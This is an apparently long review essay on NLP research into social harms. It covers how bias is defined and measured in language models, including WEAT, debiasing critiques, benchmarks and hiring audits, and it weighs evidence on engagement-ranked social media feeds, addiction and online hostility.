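Bias was not crowding out other research on harm at the companies that build the best-known chatbots. Strauss and colleagues found that company researchers increasingly concentrated on alignment (training models to behave as intended) and on testing models before release. These researchers' attention to bias had declined, and most of the influential work on it came from universities. This does not contradict Hao's account of Facebook, which concerned an earlier period and what managers chose to discuss with a journalist.

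A low count of papers may reflect a lack of data as much as a lack of interest. Companies keep records of conversations and of how long people use their products, but outsiders rarely see them. A university researcher can download a set of false news stories and train a classifier on it within days, but may need a company's help to find out whether a change to its chatbot made people stay longer.

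### Papers and the size of the harm

Gonzalez and colleagues tried to assess whether research effort matches need. They compared the number of papers on each of the 17 UN goals with priority scores from a survey of 360 sustainability researchers, and with the answers of 80 NLP researchers at ACL 2021 who were asked which social applications the field should consider. They found what they called a strong mismatch. Health, peace and education had most of the papers, while poverty and climate had hardly any, although both are pressing problems.

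Poverty is neglected in the sense that research effort falls far short of the problem's importance. But the priority scores measure how much a goal matters, not how much a language system could do about it. Gonzalez and colleagues acknowledged this and warned against assuming that every social problem has a technical solution. They suggested several reasons for the gaps, including missing data sets, a lack of expertise, better funding in fields such as healthcare, and the ease of publishing on subjects that already have benchmarks. Some of these are good reasons to work on something else, but others merely reflect how researchers get published and funded.

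The same difficulty arises with misinformation. Karamolegkou and colleagues noted that the World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2025* ranked misinformation among the top five global risks, and their model assigned about 9 per cent of papers to the topic. It is not obvious how to tell whether 9 per cent is too little, because the Forum's ranking does not measure how much damage misinformation does or how much of that damage a better detector would prevent.

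This comparison cannot be made for addictive design. The sustainability researchers never rated it because it is not a UN goal, and nobody has counted the papers on it in the Anthology. Church and colleagues may be right that the harm is large compared with the amount of research, but publication data cannot confirm it.

### Research published elsewhere

The Anthology holds only a fraction of the research that applies language processing to social problems. LeFevre, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Good Intentions Beyond ACL*, collected 309,208 papers from ACL venues and elsewhere. They counted a paper as the work of an "ACL author" if at least one of its authors had published three or more papers in ACL venues. About 72 per cent of the papers were by other authors and were published outside ACL venues.

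LeFevre and colleagues used the classifier that Gonzalez and colleagues had trained. ACL authors were roughly three times as likely to address social good when they published outside the association's venues as when they published in them. In those outside venues, researchers who were not ACL authors published almost ten times as many social-good papers as ACL authors did. In the health and medical journals that LeFevre and colleagues could identify, 14,021 of 26,734 papers concerned social good.

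The subjects differed too. In outside venues, 46.5 per cent of the social-good papers were about health and 25.1 per cent about education. The Anthology had larger shares on peace (25.6 per cent) and inequality (8.1 per cent). LeFevre and colleagues thought the larger share on peace might reflect the field's interest in hate speech. Someone who looked only at the Anthology would therefore underestimate the amount of work on language processing in medicine, and might overestimate the share of research on hate speech and inequality.

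These figures are approximate. On a test set of 200 papers from outside venues, the classifier agreed with human labellers 77.5 per cent of the time. LeFevre and colleagues also defined NLP broadly, including any paper a research database had tagged with "machine learning" or "information retrieval". One of the two papers they used to illustrate their method tests medical AI in radiology and dermatology, which many NLP researchers would not recognise as part of their field. A stricter definition would probably reduce the imbalance, but the imbalance is so large that it would be unlikely to disappear.

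The collection shows little about addictive design, because LeFevre and colleagues sorted papers by the same UN goals. It also leaves out research that uses no machine learning, which a full count would have to include. For example, an economist might pay people to give up a social media app for a month and ask how they feel afterwards, or a psychologist might interview people who have become attached to a chatbot. The collection would include neither study, although both would address the harm that Church and colleagues had in mind.

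If other fields do cover addictive design well, NLP researchers have less reason to repeat their studies. But they know how to build and adjust the models involved, while a psychologist can establish that a chatbot makes some users dependent without knowing how to retrain the reward model that contributes to it. A shortage of papers on adjusting models to reduce dependence would therefore matter even if the literature on addiction were large.

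### How much of the first premise holds

Whether NLP research on harm is "mostly about bias and fairness" depends on what one counts as bias. Among the hand-labelled papers from ACL 2020, misinformation outranked bias mitigation. The larger and more recent count supports the claim better, because inclusion and AI harms were the two largest domains and grew fastest. Counting toxic language as bias, as Church and colleagues sometimes did, strengthens the claim further. Papers on bias and inclusion have probably outnumbered papers on misinformation in recent years, but nobody has reliably measured by how much.

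The data do rule out the stronger claim that the field has ignored misinformation. Even if half of the 4,200 labels were wrong, more than 2,000 papers from about six years would remain. Karamolegkou and colleagues also listed more than 30 data sets for detecting fake news, tracing rumours, checking claims and related tasks. The argument that NLP has failed on misinformation must therefore be that the work has done little good. The list gives that argument some support, because nearly all its measures of success are scores for sorting texts correctly or finding the right evidence, and none records whether people believed or shared fewer falsehoods.

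The claim of neglect is more plausible for addictive design. Strauss and colleagues found no papers on it among thousands from leading institutions, and 33 specialists who surveyed the field's social contribution mentioned it only in passing. This evidence is indirect, and research on chatbot dependence has since started to appear. Still, for the years up to early 2025, a proper count of the Anthology would very likely find only a small fraction as many papers on addictive design as on misinformation.

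## Bias: what the word has meant and what the research has achieved

NLP researchers use "bias" both for a statistical property of a system and for an injustice to people, often without saying which they mean. Hovy and Prabhumoye (2021), in *Five sources of bias in natural language processing*, defined bias statistically, as a mismatch between the ideal and actual distributions of labels and user attributes when developers train a system or people use it. They stressed that bias itself is neither good nor bad. People rely on prior expectations all the time, and an expectation becomes a problem when someone keeps it despite contrary evidence or applies it where it doesn't belong.

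Even this definition needs a moral judgement, since somebody has to decide what the ideal distribution is. Suppose nine in ten of the nurses in a collection of text are women. A model that gives a high probability to a nurse being a woman matches the text, which may be what a historian of the profession wants. A translation system that does the same will refer to some male nurses as women.

In *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2016) examined a widely used model that had learned from web text. The model associated flowers with pleasant words and insects with unpleasant ones, which is morally neutral. It had also picked up prejudices about race and gender, and facts such as which careers employ more women. All of these are biases in the statistical sense, but only some of them are unfair to anyone.

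When researchers use "bias" to mean an injustice, they usually mean either allocational harm, an unfair distribution of things like jobs or credit, or representational harm, which demeans a group or leaves it out. A CV filter that rejects qualified women does allocational harm, even if nobody sees its output. Insulting search results about an ethnic group are an example of representational harm, whether or not anyone loses a job because of them.

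Even within research on racial bias, the word "bias" covers very different faults. *Language (Technology) is Power* (Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues, 2020) gives three examples that researchers had all called racial bias. A program placed African American names closer to unpleasant words than it placed European American names, a sentiment tool scored sentences differently depending on which group's names they contained, and toxicity detectors rated tweets in African American English as more offensive than other tweets. The first two concern how a system treats text about Black people and the third concerns how it treats text they write, so a developer could correct the handling of names without fixing the dialect problem.

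### Five places where bias gets in

Hovy and Prabhumoye traced bias to five sources: the data, the labels people attach to it, the way a system represents words, the model, and the research design.

Many tools for analysing grammar were trained on newspaper articles from the 1980s and 1990s, written mostly by white, educated, middle-aged men. The tools therefore work best on text that resembles the journalism of that period. Labels add a second distortion if the annotators who supply them don't share the writers' norms. Sap and colleagues found in 2019 that annotators mistook harmless banter for hate speech because they did not know how the speakers normally talked to each other. Annotators can also disagree without anyone being wrong. Some treat "social media" as an adjective and a noun, others as a compound of two nouns, and a system that accepts only one answer will mark the other as a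 mistake.

Word representations can carry associations from one program into another, as the next part explains. A model can also exaggerate an imbalance in its data. If 70 per cent of the cooks in the training examples are women, a model trained only to maximize accuracy may predict "woman" for every cook. Research design includes the choice of languages and subjects, which Hovy and Spruit had discussed as over- and underexposure.

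Some countermeasures are simple. Researchers can publish a "data statement" that describes whose language a data set contains, remove some examples from over-represented groups, or collect more from other groups. They can ask several people to label each item and use the disagreements in training. But balanced data would not correct a badly chosen label. Hovy and Prabhumoye noted that developers also need to keep checking a data set for as long as people use it.

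### A test for word embeddings

For several years, research on bias focused on word embeddings. An embedding represents each word as a vector, a list of numbers that a program learns from the text surrounding the word. Words that appear in similar contexts get similar vectors. Researchers measure the similarity of two vectors by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles.

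Caliskan and colleagues introduced the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), modelled on a psychological test that measures how quickly people pair certain words. WEAT compares two sets of target words, X and Y, by their similarity to two sets of attribute words, A and B. The first step gives each target word w an association score:

s(w) = average cosine between w and the words in A − average cosine between w and the words in B

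The second step compares the two target sets:

d = (average s over X − average s over Y) ÷ standard deviation of s over all the target words

Suppose X contains "physics" and "chemistry", Y contains "poetry" and "dance", A contains male words and B contains female words. The cosines below are invented.

| Word | Average cosine with male words | Average cosine with female words | s |
|---|---|---|---|
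| physics | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| chemistry | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| poetry | 0.25 | 0.35 | −0.10 |
| dance | 0.20 | 0.40 | −0.20 |

The science words average 0.15 and the arts words −0.15, a difference of 0.30. The standard deviation of the four scores is about 0.18, so the effect size, d, is about 1.64. Psychologists conventionally call a d above 0.8 a large effect. A real test uses more words and measures how often a random division of the target words would give a result at least as large.

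The score is purely relative, so adding 0.30 to every s in the example would put all four words on the male side but leave d at 1.64. In Caliskan and colleagues' test of age, both young and old people's names were closer to the pleasant words than to the unpleasant ones, according to *ML-EAT* (2024). Yet the test's effect of 1.21 seems to mean that the embedding links young people's names with pleasant words and old people's names with unpleasant ones.

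### Debiasing that hid the bias

In 2016, Bolukbasi and colleagues proposed a way to remove gender bias from word embeddings. They identified a "gender direction", roughly the difference between the vectors for "he" and "she", and measured a word's bias by how far its vector extended in that direction. They then reduced that distance to zero for every word that is not gendered by definition. "Nurse" became equally close to "he" and "she", and the embeddings still did well on standard tests of word similarity. Zhao and colleagues later pursued the same aim during training, by pushing information about gender into a single number in each vector that a developer could discard.

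Gonen and Goldberg's *Lipstick on a Pig* (2019) found that both methods mostly hid the bias. "Nurse" was no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it was still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher". The methods changed how words related to the gender direction but left most of their relations to each other unchanged.

To measure how much gender bias remains in debiased word embeddings, Gonen and Goldberg took the 1,000 words with the strongest original bias, half male and half female, and had a program sort them into two groups by their vectors alone. With Bolukbasi and colleagues' debiased embeddings, the groups matched the original bias for 92.5 per cent of the words, compared with 99.9 per cent before debiasing. With Zhao and colleagues' method, the figure was 85.6 per cent, compared with 100 per cent for ordinary embeddings. Gonen and Goldberg also trained a classifier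 on 1,000 biased words and used it to predict the bias of 4,000 others. It was right 88.9 per cent of the time with Bolukbasi and colleagues' method and 96.5 per cent with Zhao and colleagues', compared with 50 per cent for random guessing.

A CV-screening program that never sees an applicant's gender could still learn to prefer words that men tend to use. Gonen and Goldberg showed that debiased embeddings still contain plenty of information about which words are associated with men. They did not test a screening program, so their results don't show that one would use this information to discriminate.

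### Scores that did not predict harm

Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020), in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, tested whether WEAT predicts how a finished system treats people. Caliskan and colleagues had used WEAT to show that text contains human-like biases, but others later used it to judge whether a model was biased. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues counted 34 conference papers since the start of 2020 that used WEAT or its sentence-level version. They knew of no research confirming that a better score led to a fairer system.

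The researchers trained hundreds of models, some for coreference resolution and others for hate speech detection in English and Spanish. Coreference resolution means working out whom a word such as "she" refers to. A biased system might fail to connect "she" with "the farmer" in a sentence where the farmer is a woman. The researchers made some embeddings less biased and others more biased, then checked whether WEAT scores rose and fell with the gaps in performance between groups. They measured performance by recall, the share of real cases that a system finds, and precision, the share of its positive answers that are correct.

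In coreference resolution, the gaps widened moderately as WEAT rose, but only with one of the two types of embedding. In English hate speech detection, there was no overall relationship between WEAT and the gaps. For recall, the correlation was positive when the researchers had altered finished embeddings and negative when they had altered the training text, so the two cancelled out. In Spanish, there was no overall positive correlation for bias about gender or migrants. The choice of embedding could also reverse the direction of a gap. Before any adjustment, precision for English hate speech was ten points higher when the target was men rather than women with one type of embedding, and four points lower with the other.

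The Spanish experiments also showed that a bias test can work badly when translated into another language. An earlier translation of WEAT had kept names such as "Amy", which is uncommon in Spanish and sounds upper-class. Most of its nouns for science and art were grammatically feminine, which affects their vectors regardless of what people think about women in science. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues had to rebuild the word lists before they could use them.

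Later work partly explains the failure. *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) repeats the comparison with word lists drawn from the tasks themselves, so that both measures concern the same bias. The correlation was then moderate to high for coreference but still weak or absent for hate speech. Even an embedding with a WEAT score of zero left a performance gap of about 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. *Choose Your Lenses* (2022) reports that a different internal measure correlated strongly with performance gaps when researchers calculated both on the same data set. When they calculated the internal measure on another data set, it explained only 2.5 per cent of the variation in the gaps.

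An internal measure can therefore be useful if someone has matched it to a particular task and checked it there. But checking it requires a test of the task itself, which already measures bias in that task directly. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) reports a similar gap between the associations that researchers find in a model and the decisions it makes.

### Benchmarks and audits of language models

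As language models replaced simple embeddings, researchers began to compare the probabilities a model assigns to different sentences. The benchmarks StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs compare a stereotypical sentence with a less stereotypical one. StereoSet's main score combines fairness with fluency, so a model cannot score well by treating groups equally but producing nonsense.

In 2021, Blodgett and other colleagues examined four benchmarks, including these two, and found that their creators often had not made clear what they were measuring. Some items did not contain a meaningful stereotype. *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* (2025) adds that StereoSet has far more items on some subjects than on others. A developer could improve a model's overall score by working on the common subjects, even if the model remained biased about gender or religion, which have fewer items. People may also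 disagree about items such as "Asians are good at math", which some would consider a compliment.

Developers of current chatbots often report results on BBQ, a question-answering benchmark that Parrish and colleagues published in 2022. A typical item might describe a teenager and a pensioner at a bank and ask which of them forgot a password. With no other information, the correct answer is that nobody can tell, and a model that picks the pensioner has relied on a stereotype. A second version adds a sentence that reveals who forgot it, and sometimes it was the teenager. Models that have merely learned to refuse will get this version wrong. BBQ is closer to real use than a comparison of vectors, but few people ask chatbots such questions, and a good score does not show how the model would treat job applicants.

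Audits test that more directly by changing a person's apparent identity and comparing the decisions. Hofmann and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2024 that language models assigned less prestigious jobs to writers of African American English than to writers of standard American English, and were more likely to convict them in hypothetical trials. When the researchers asked openly about Black people, the models' descriptions were much more favourable, so testing only for explicit stereotypes would have missed the problem.

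In 2025, Karvonen and Marks tested several commercial and open models on hiring. When they added realistic details, such as a company's name and a rule to accept only the top 10 per cent, interview rates differed by up to 12 per cent between groups, favouring Black candidates over white ones and women over men. Earlier studies had suggested that an instruction not to discriminate was enough to prevent such bias. In medicine, Omar and colleagues gave nine models 1,000 emergency cases in 2025, changing only the description of the patient. The models recommended mental health assessments more often for some groups, including gay and transgender patients, and advanced scans more often for people on high incomes.

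Companies have since replaced the models in these studies, so the exact figures are out of date. The studies are more useful for showing that the size of a bias, and even which group it favours, depends on the task and the wording, so no single score can certify that a general-purpose model is fair. According to *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage*, researchers increasingly treat bias as "a family of context-dependent measurements".

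### Who is harmed, and how

The research had problems besides technical faults in its measures. In their 2020 survey of 146 papers, Blodgett and colleagues compared the harms that motivated each paper with the harms its methods addressed. Embeddings were the most common subject, with 54 papers, followed by coreference resolution with 20. The table excludes surveys and frameworks, and a paper could fall into more than one category.

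| Category | Papers motivated by it | Papers with a technique for it |
|---|---|---|
| Allocational harm | 30 | 4 |
| Stereotyping | 50 | 58 |
| Other representational harm | 52 | 43 |
| Questionable correlations between a system's behaviour and features of language | 47 | 42 |
| Vague or unstated | 23 | 0 |

The first row shows the most serious gap. Thirty papers raised the prospect of unfair decisions about things like jobs, but only four had a way to measure or reduce them. Researchers often described a stereotype in an embedding, suggested that it might one day affect CV screening, and then measured only the stereotype. Blodgett and colleagues thought this also undersold the research, because demeaning a group is harmful in itself and worth studying even if it doesn't affect hiring.

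About a third of the papers gave no apparent moral reason for concern and often treated bias as a matter of accuracy. Others warned of "problematic biases" without explaining who would suffer or how. The papers generally neglected work outside NLP, except for those on stereotyping. WEAT drew on psychology, and some researchers had built tests around the finding that people tend to like women less if they succeed at stereotypically male tasks.

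Blodgett and colleagues made three recommendations. Researchers should draw on existing work about language and social hierarchy, and treat representational harm as serious in itself. They should state explicitly which behaviour is harmful, in what way, to whom and why. They should also study how people in affected communities use and experience language systems, and who has the power to decide what gets built.

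Church and colleagues offered their comparison of citations as further evidence that the field is insular, but it is weak evidence that research on bias has little influence elsewhere. The papers citing the survey were less than three years old, whereas the most-cited work in its bibliography, by the legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw, had collected its 10,663 citations since 1989. The comparison also concerns only one survey, published at a computing conference and addressed to NLP researchers, who were likely to be its main readers. Finding out who uses research on bias would require tracing citations of the 146 papers themselves, in court cases, regulations and company policies as well as journals.

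The survey is stronger evidence, and it partly supports critics who think the field has misdirected its effort. But a study that measures the wrong thing is as much a reason to improve research on bias as to do less of it, and whether bias should be the field's top priority is a separate question.

### Injustice instead of harm

In *Moving beyond harm*, Schulz, Lanzing and Martinez Brenner (2025) checked whether researchers had followed this advice. They found 207 papers from 2022 in the ACL Anthology on discrimination by language systems and read a random sample of 50. Only 22 tried to explain why the behaviour they studied was wrong. Half cited non-technical work on the subject, and seven of those cited Blodgett and colleagues. All but one offered a technical solution or a way of measuring bias as the main contribution. The usual explanation was that training data made a system biased,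 and that this bias made its behaviour wrong.

Schulz and colleagues blamed this partly on vocabulary. They argued that "bias" cannot provide the ethical basis for the research, because finding a bias does not show that anyone has been wronged. They considered "harm" a better basis, but argued that harm is neither sufficient nor necessary for discrimination.

Harm is not sufficient because people can suffer it without being wronged. A falling coconut harms the person it hits, and a lawful punishment may harm an offender, but neither is discrimination. To show that harm is not necessary either, Schulz and colleagues cited the Kenyan workers who earned less than $2 an hour for labelling toxic text to make ChatGPT safer. The pay was arguably good by local standards, so economic harm is hard to show, and some workers might escape psychological damage. Schulz and colleagues held that the arrangement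 would still be unjust, because it grew out of colonial exploitation and distributes opportunities unfairly. Offering the workers free therapy might reduce the harm without removing the injustice.

They proposed structural injustice as the central idea instead, following the philosopher Sally Haslanger. For her, a structure is a network of social positions and relations that people's practices create. It is unjust if those practices distort people's understanding of what is valuable, or organise people in wrongful ways, such as by distributing resources unfairly. Injustice becomes systemic when a complex system maintains the structure and shapes people to fit it. A researcher who starts from this idea has to consider who builds a model, who uses it and what it helps them do, as well as its output. For example, a perfectly accurate face recognition system could still help police to oppress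 a minority, and better data on that minority's faces might make the oppression worse.

Schulz and colleagues answered two objections. The first was that NLP researchers naturally look for technical solutions. They replied that the field should study whatever the problem requires, with help from other disciplines, not just what engineers can do. The second was that a technical approach would be fine if it worked. They replied that huge investment had not yet produced a solution.

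A better reply is that the usual definition of allocational harm already includes unfairness, since it covers the unfair distribution of jobs or loans, so falling coconuts and lawful punishments were never counterexamples. The Kenyan case is a serious complaint about working conditions, but it is not obviously a case of a language system discriminating. Someone could reasonably say that underpaid workers are harmed compared with what they are owed. "Injustice" is also as easy to use without explanation as "bias". Schulz and colleagues admitted that its definition is contested and hoped the difficulty would make researchers think harder, but there is little reason to expect this of people who have not explained the simpler terms.

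Measuring harm also lets engineers test their fixes. If a hiring system rejects qualified women more often than qualified men, an engineer can change it and see whether the gap closes. Haslanger's definition provides no comparable test, but it is more useful for the earlier decision of whether to build or deploy the system at all, which measuring error rates cannot settle.

### Remedies that worked, and where

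Some narrow technical solutions exist, although Schulz and colleagues concluded that there are none. Sap and colleagues found that annotators were significantly less likely to label tweets in African American English as offensive if they had first been told about the dialect. A company that trains a toxicity filter can give its annotators the same information at almost no cost. Webster and colleagues published a gender-balanced data set for coreference resolution in 2018, and others have reduced gender bias by adding copies of training sentences with the genders swapped. Remedies like these suit faults with a clear cause and a clear test, such as worse performance for one group.

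Remedies for stereotypes in general-purpose models have a weaker record. Meade and colleagues reported in 2022 that better scores on StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs could come with changes in a model's general ability to handle language, which makes it hard to know whether the model had become less prejudiced or simply worse at language. Karvonen and Marks had more success by concentrating on decisions. They removed the directions associated with race and gender inside open models, and differences in interview rates usually fell below 1 per cent. The method resembles the one that Gonen and Goldberg criticised, but Karvonen and Marks judged it by who got an interview. It requires access to the model's internals, so an employer that uses a commercial model through a website can't apply it.

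Church and colleagues chose face recognition as their example of success. It belongs to computer vision, not NLP, but the audit behind that success is a useful model. Buolamwini and Gebru tested commercial programs that guess a person's gender from a photograph, and reported errors separately by sex and skin colour. The error rate was at most 0.8 per cent for lighter-skinned men and as high as 34.7 per cent for darker-skinned women. Church and colleagues pointed to the limits on face recognition that followed, including legislation in Washington State and Massachusetts and Microsoft's restrictions on access to its technology.

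They did not show that the audit caused these limits. Many people also objected to police surveillance, and would have done so even if the programs had worked equally well for everyone. But the audit named real products and gave results that a legislator could understand without knowing how the programs worked. The audit also weakens the claim that a focus on bias confines people to technical repairs. The companies could have just collected more photographs of darker-skinned women, but some governments and at least one company also restricted the technology's use.

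Language models are harder to audit in this way. A program that guesses gender from photographs has one use, whereas one chatbot may screen job applicants, summarise medical notes and write school reports. Each use needs its own test, and a company may replace the model before researchers publish the results.

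## Engagement and addiction in social media feeds

A social media feed is harder to audit than a hiring model, which anyone can test by sending it CVs that differ only in the applicant's name. Every user sees a different feed, and the company can change the ranking without telling anybody. Researchers have therefore paid volunteers to switch settings or use social media less, and have written software that rearranges posts before people see them.

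### How a feed orders posts

Early social networks simply showed the latest posts from the accounts a user followed. Most platforms now use a recommender system, which works roughly like this:

1. It gathers posts the user might see, including some from accounts the user does not follow.
2. For each post, it predicts the probability that this user will click, reply, share and so on.
3. It multiplies each probability by a weight that the company has chosen, and adds up the results.
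4. It sorts the posts by score, highest first.

In April 2023, Twitter (now X) predicted ten kinds of engagement, including replying, retweeting and staying on a tweet for at least two minutes, according to *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025).

Suppose a platform gives a click a weight of 1, a share 5 and a reply 10. The weights and probabilities in this example are invented.

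| Post | Click | Reply | Share | Score | Does the user want to see it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A stranger insults the user's political party | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.04 | 1.55 | No |
| A friend announces a new job | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.75 | Indifferent |
| A long article about local flood defences | 0.30 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.60 | Yes |

The insult's score is 0.15 × 1 + 0.12 × 10 + 0.04 × 5 = 1.55, so it goes to the top of the feed and the article to the bottom. The user would have chosen the opposite order. The predictions may still be accurate, since many people do reply to insults. If the company cut the weight on replies from 10 to 1, the insult would score 0.47, the friend's news 0.30 and the article 0.51. The article would then come first, but the insult would still rank above the friend's news.

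Economists distinguish revealed preferences, which they infer from what people do, from stated preferences, which are what people say they want. They usually trust revealed preferences more, because survey answers can predict behaviour poorly. Lerman (2026), in *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms*, argued that feeds are an exception because clicks and replies mostly record fast, emotional reactions, which are also the easiest to predict. The system then shows people more of whatever provoked those reactions and trains on their new responses.

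Platforms collect some stated preferences, through "Show less" buttons and short surveys about individual posts. Milli and colleagues cited a workshop at which experts on seven platforms agreed that using such surveys in ranking can make users more likely to stay. But people answer few surveys and click on many posts, so ranking still depends mostly on engagement.

Feed recommenders use NLP at several points. A new post has no record of clicks, so a system can turn its text into a vector and estimate how users will react from their reactions to similar posts. Classifiers can also remove or demote abusive posts before ranking begins. Other parts of a recommender need no language processing, such as finding users with similar histories and showing each of them what the others liked.

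### Addiction, habit and enjoyment

*Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2021) uses a definition of addiction from economics that has two parts. The first is habit formation, meaning that using a product today increases the desire to use it tomorrow. The second is a self-control problem, meaning that people use the product more than they would have chosen in advance. Cigarettes typically involve both. Someone who watches cooking videos for two hours every evening, enjoys them and would happily plan to do the same tomorrow is a heavy user with a habit but no self-control problem, so calling this person an addict would be misleading.

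On this view, a feature is addictive if it widens the gap between how long people use a product and how long they would have chosen to. Nie (2025), in *Algorithmic Addiction by Design*, lists the features usually blamed: personalised recommendations, autoplay, posts that soon disappear, and infinite scroll, which removes the natural stopping point at the bottom of a page. Nie was arguing for regulation and did not test whether these features widen the gap.

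Researchers in human–computer interaction call designs that steer users against their own interests "dark patterns". Mildner, Fidel and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative Study of How People With and Without ADHD Recognise...*, built a mock social network and asked 135 people to open an account and write a comment. Participants recognised few of the dark patterns, and those with ADHD did no worse than the others. The tasks were short, so the results are weak evidence of how long such designs keep people on a real app.

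Psychologists tend to measure addiction by questionnaire. *Life Satisfaction and Instagram Addiction among University Students during the COVID-19 Pandemic* describes one that scores six symptoms from 1 to 5 and treats a total of 24 or more as addictive behaviour. It also interprets a higher score as "a more positive attitude towards Instagram", which sounds more like enjoyment. *Instagram Addiction in Italian Young Adults* (2025) traces problematic use to frequent use that becomes a habit, combined with reliance on the platform to cope with stress. That could describe a commuter who scrolls on the train to calm down and doesn't want to stop.

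### Paying people to use their phones less

Allcott and colleagues tested separately for habit formation and self-control problems. In 2020 they recruited about 2,000 American adults through Facebook and Instagram advertisements, and each participant installed an app that recorded time spent on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers.

To test for habit, the researchers offered a randomly chosen group $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use, for three weeks. The group used the six apps for 56 minutes a day less than the control group, a fall of 39 per cent. They still used them for 19 minutes a day less in the three weeks after the payments stopped, and 12 minutes less in the next three. If there were no habit, use should have returned to normal as soon as the payments stopped.

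To test for self-control problems, the researchers gave another random group a way to set daily time limits. A limit took effect the next day, and users usually couldn't override it immediately. Nobody paid them to set limits, but 78 per cent set limits that restricted their use and kept them to the end. Average use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16 per cent, over 12 weeks. Participants would give up $4.20 on average to keep the feature for three weeks. Their willingness to pay for limits suggests that they expected to overuse their phones without them.

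The researchers then estimated how much less people would use the apps if they had no self-control problem. Their model put the reduction at 48 minutes a day, or 31 per cent of use. This is larger than 22 minutes because using an app less today also weakens tomorrow's habit. The model assumes, among other things, that habits fade at a steady rate, though most of the alternatives they tried gave larger effects.

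The figure of 31 per cent of "social media use" covers six apps, including web browsers, which people also use for shopping, work and reading the news. The participants had volunteered for a study of phone use, and the survey walked them through setting limits that matched their ideal screen time, which probably made the limits more effective. The study also took place early in the pandemic and before the boom in short videos, so current apps may be harder to stop using.

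In a later policy brief, also called *Digital addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) gave more detail on how people differed. Self-control problems accounted for less than 10 minutes a day for 22 per cent of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13 per cent. About 42 per cent did not want to change how long they spent on their phones. It would be wrong to describe social media users in general as addicts, or to use the average to dismiss the people who lose more than 100 minutes a day.

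Another objection to the word "addiction" is that DSM-5, the main American manual of mental disorders, recognises gambling disorder but has no diagnosis for social media addiction. Some supposed symptoms are also very common. Over 70 per cent of the participants often or always checked their phones on waking, perhaps only because they used them as alarm clocks. The economic definition avoids this problem because it depends on what people want for themselves. But it is much easier to meet than a psychiatrist's definition would be, and people who meet it may suffer only minor harm.

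The experiment also did not test the design of the apps. Participants reported similar trouble with exercise, diet and saving for retirement, so difficulty limiting app use does not by itself show that the design is responsible. To show that a recommender system causes overuse, researchers would have to change its recommendations and measure whether people came closer to the screen time they wanted.

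### Likes as intermittent rewards

Church and colleagues' slot-machine comparison comes from the psychologist B. F. Skinner, who found that animals keep pressing a lever longer when it delivers food unpredictably than when it delivers food every time. Church and colleagues also quoted Sean Parker, Facebook's first president, on giving users "a little dopamine hit every once in a while" to get them to post more and collect more likes.

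The general effect is well established in laboratories, but the case for its role in social media rests mostly on analogy. The works by Skinner that Church and colleagues cited date from 1953 to 1986. Parker's remark is good evidence of what he thought Facebook was doing, but not that it worked for the reason he gave. Nie cited brain scans from 2021 in which personalised TikTok videos produced more activity in areas linked with addiction than non-personalised videos did. Those areas also respond to ordinary pleasures, and the comparison did not test the timing of rewards.

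Intermittent rewards could explain the lasting reduction in use that Allcott and colleagues measured, but so could simpler causes. People who use an app less may lose track of conversations there or find other ways to fill their time. A direct test would deliver some users' likes at random intervals and others' once a day at a fixed time, then compare how often each group opened the app. This test would be easy for platforms to run but hard for outsiders.

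### Facebook outages and attacks on refugees

The best statistical evidence Church and colleagues cite that engagement leads to violence is Müller and Schwarz's study of Germany, which found that anti-refugee sentiment on Facebook predicted crimes against refugees. By itself, this correlation could simply reflect that towns more hostile to refugees have both more hostile posts and more violence.

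Müller and Schwarz used Facebook and internet outages to separate the two explanations. An outage stops people in a town from reading or sharing posts, but is unlikely to change their underlying prejudice. The correlation between hostile posts and attacks disappeared during outages, whereas it should have persisted if prejudice alone explained the attacks. This is much stronger evidence than a comparison between towns.

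However, an outage cuts off the whole platform, and Facebook might have spread the same hostility if it had shown every post in chronological order. Müller and Schwarz's conclusion, that social media can help turn online hate speech into violent crime, is about social media in general. To isolate the effect of machine learning, researchers have to change the ranking and keep everything else the same.

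### What engagement ranking promotes

Milli and colleagues compared two versions of each participant's Twitter feed. In February 2023, 806 American users installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets the ranking system would have shown them. The researchers also collected the ten latest tweets from accounts each person followed. Participants then rated all the tweets in random order, without seeing which version each came from.

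The table gives the difference between the ranked tweets and the latest ones in standard deviations (SD), a unit based on how much ratings normally vary. Researchers conventionally call a difference of 0.2 SD small and 0.5 SD medium.

| Outcome | Difference for the ranked feed |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 SD |
| Hostility towards a political out-group | +0.24 SD |
| Reader's feelings about their own political opponents | −0.17 SD (worse) |
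| Whether the reader wanted such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 SD |
| Whether the reader wanted such tweets, political tweets only | −0.18 SD |

The ranked feed was slightly better than the chronological one at giving people the posts they said they wanted, but worse for political posts. In Twitter's own earlier experiments, ranking made people spend more time on the site, so time spent is a bad guide to whether people value the political posts they see.

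Milli and colleagues also sorted each person's tweets by whether that person said they wanted to see them. The resulting feed was less angry and less partisan, but mainly because it contained fewer tweets from the other side and fewer attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the reader's opponents were about as common as before. A platform that gave people what they asked for might therefore show them less anger, but also less that they disagree with. This result is tentative because the researchers had only about twenty tweets per person to choose from.

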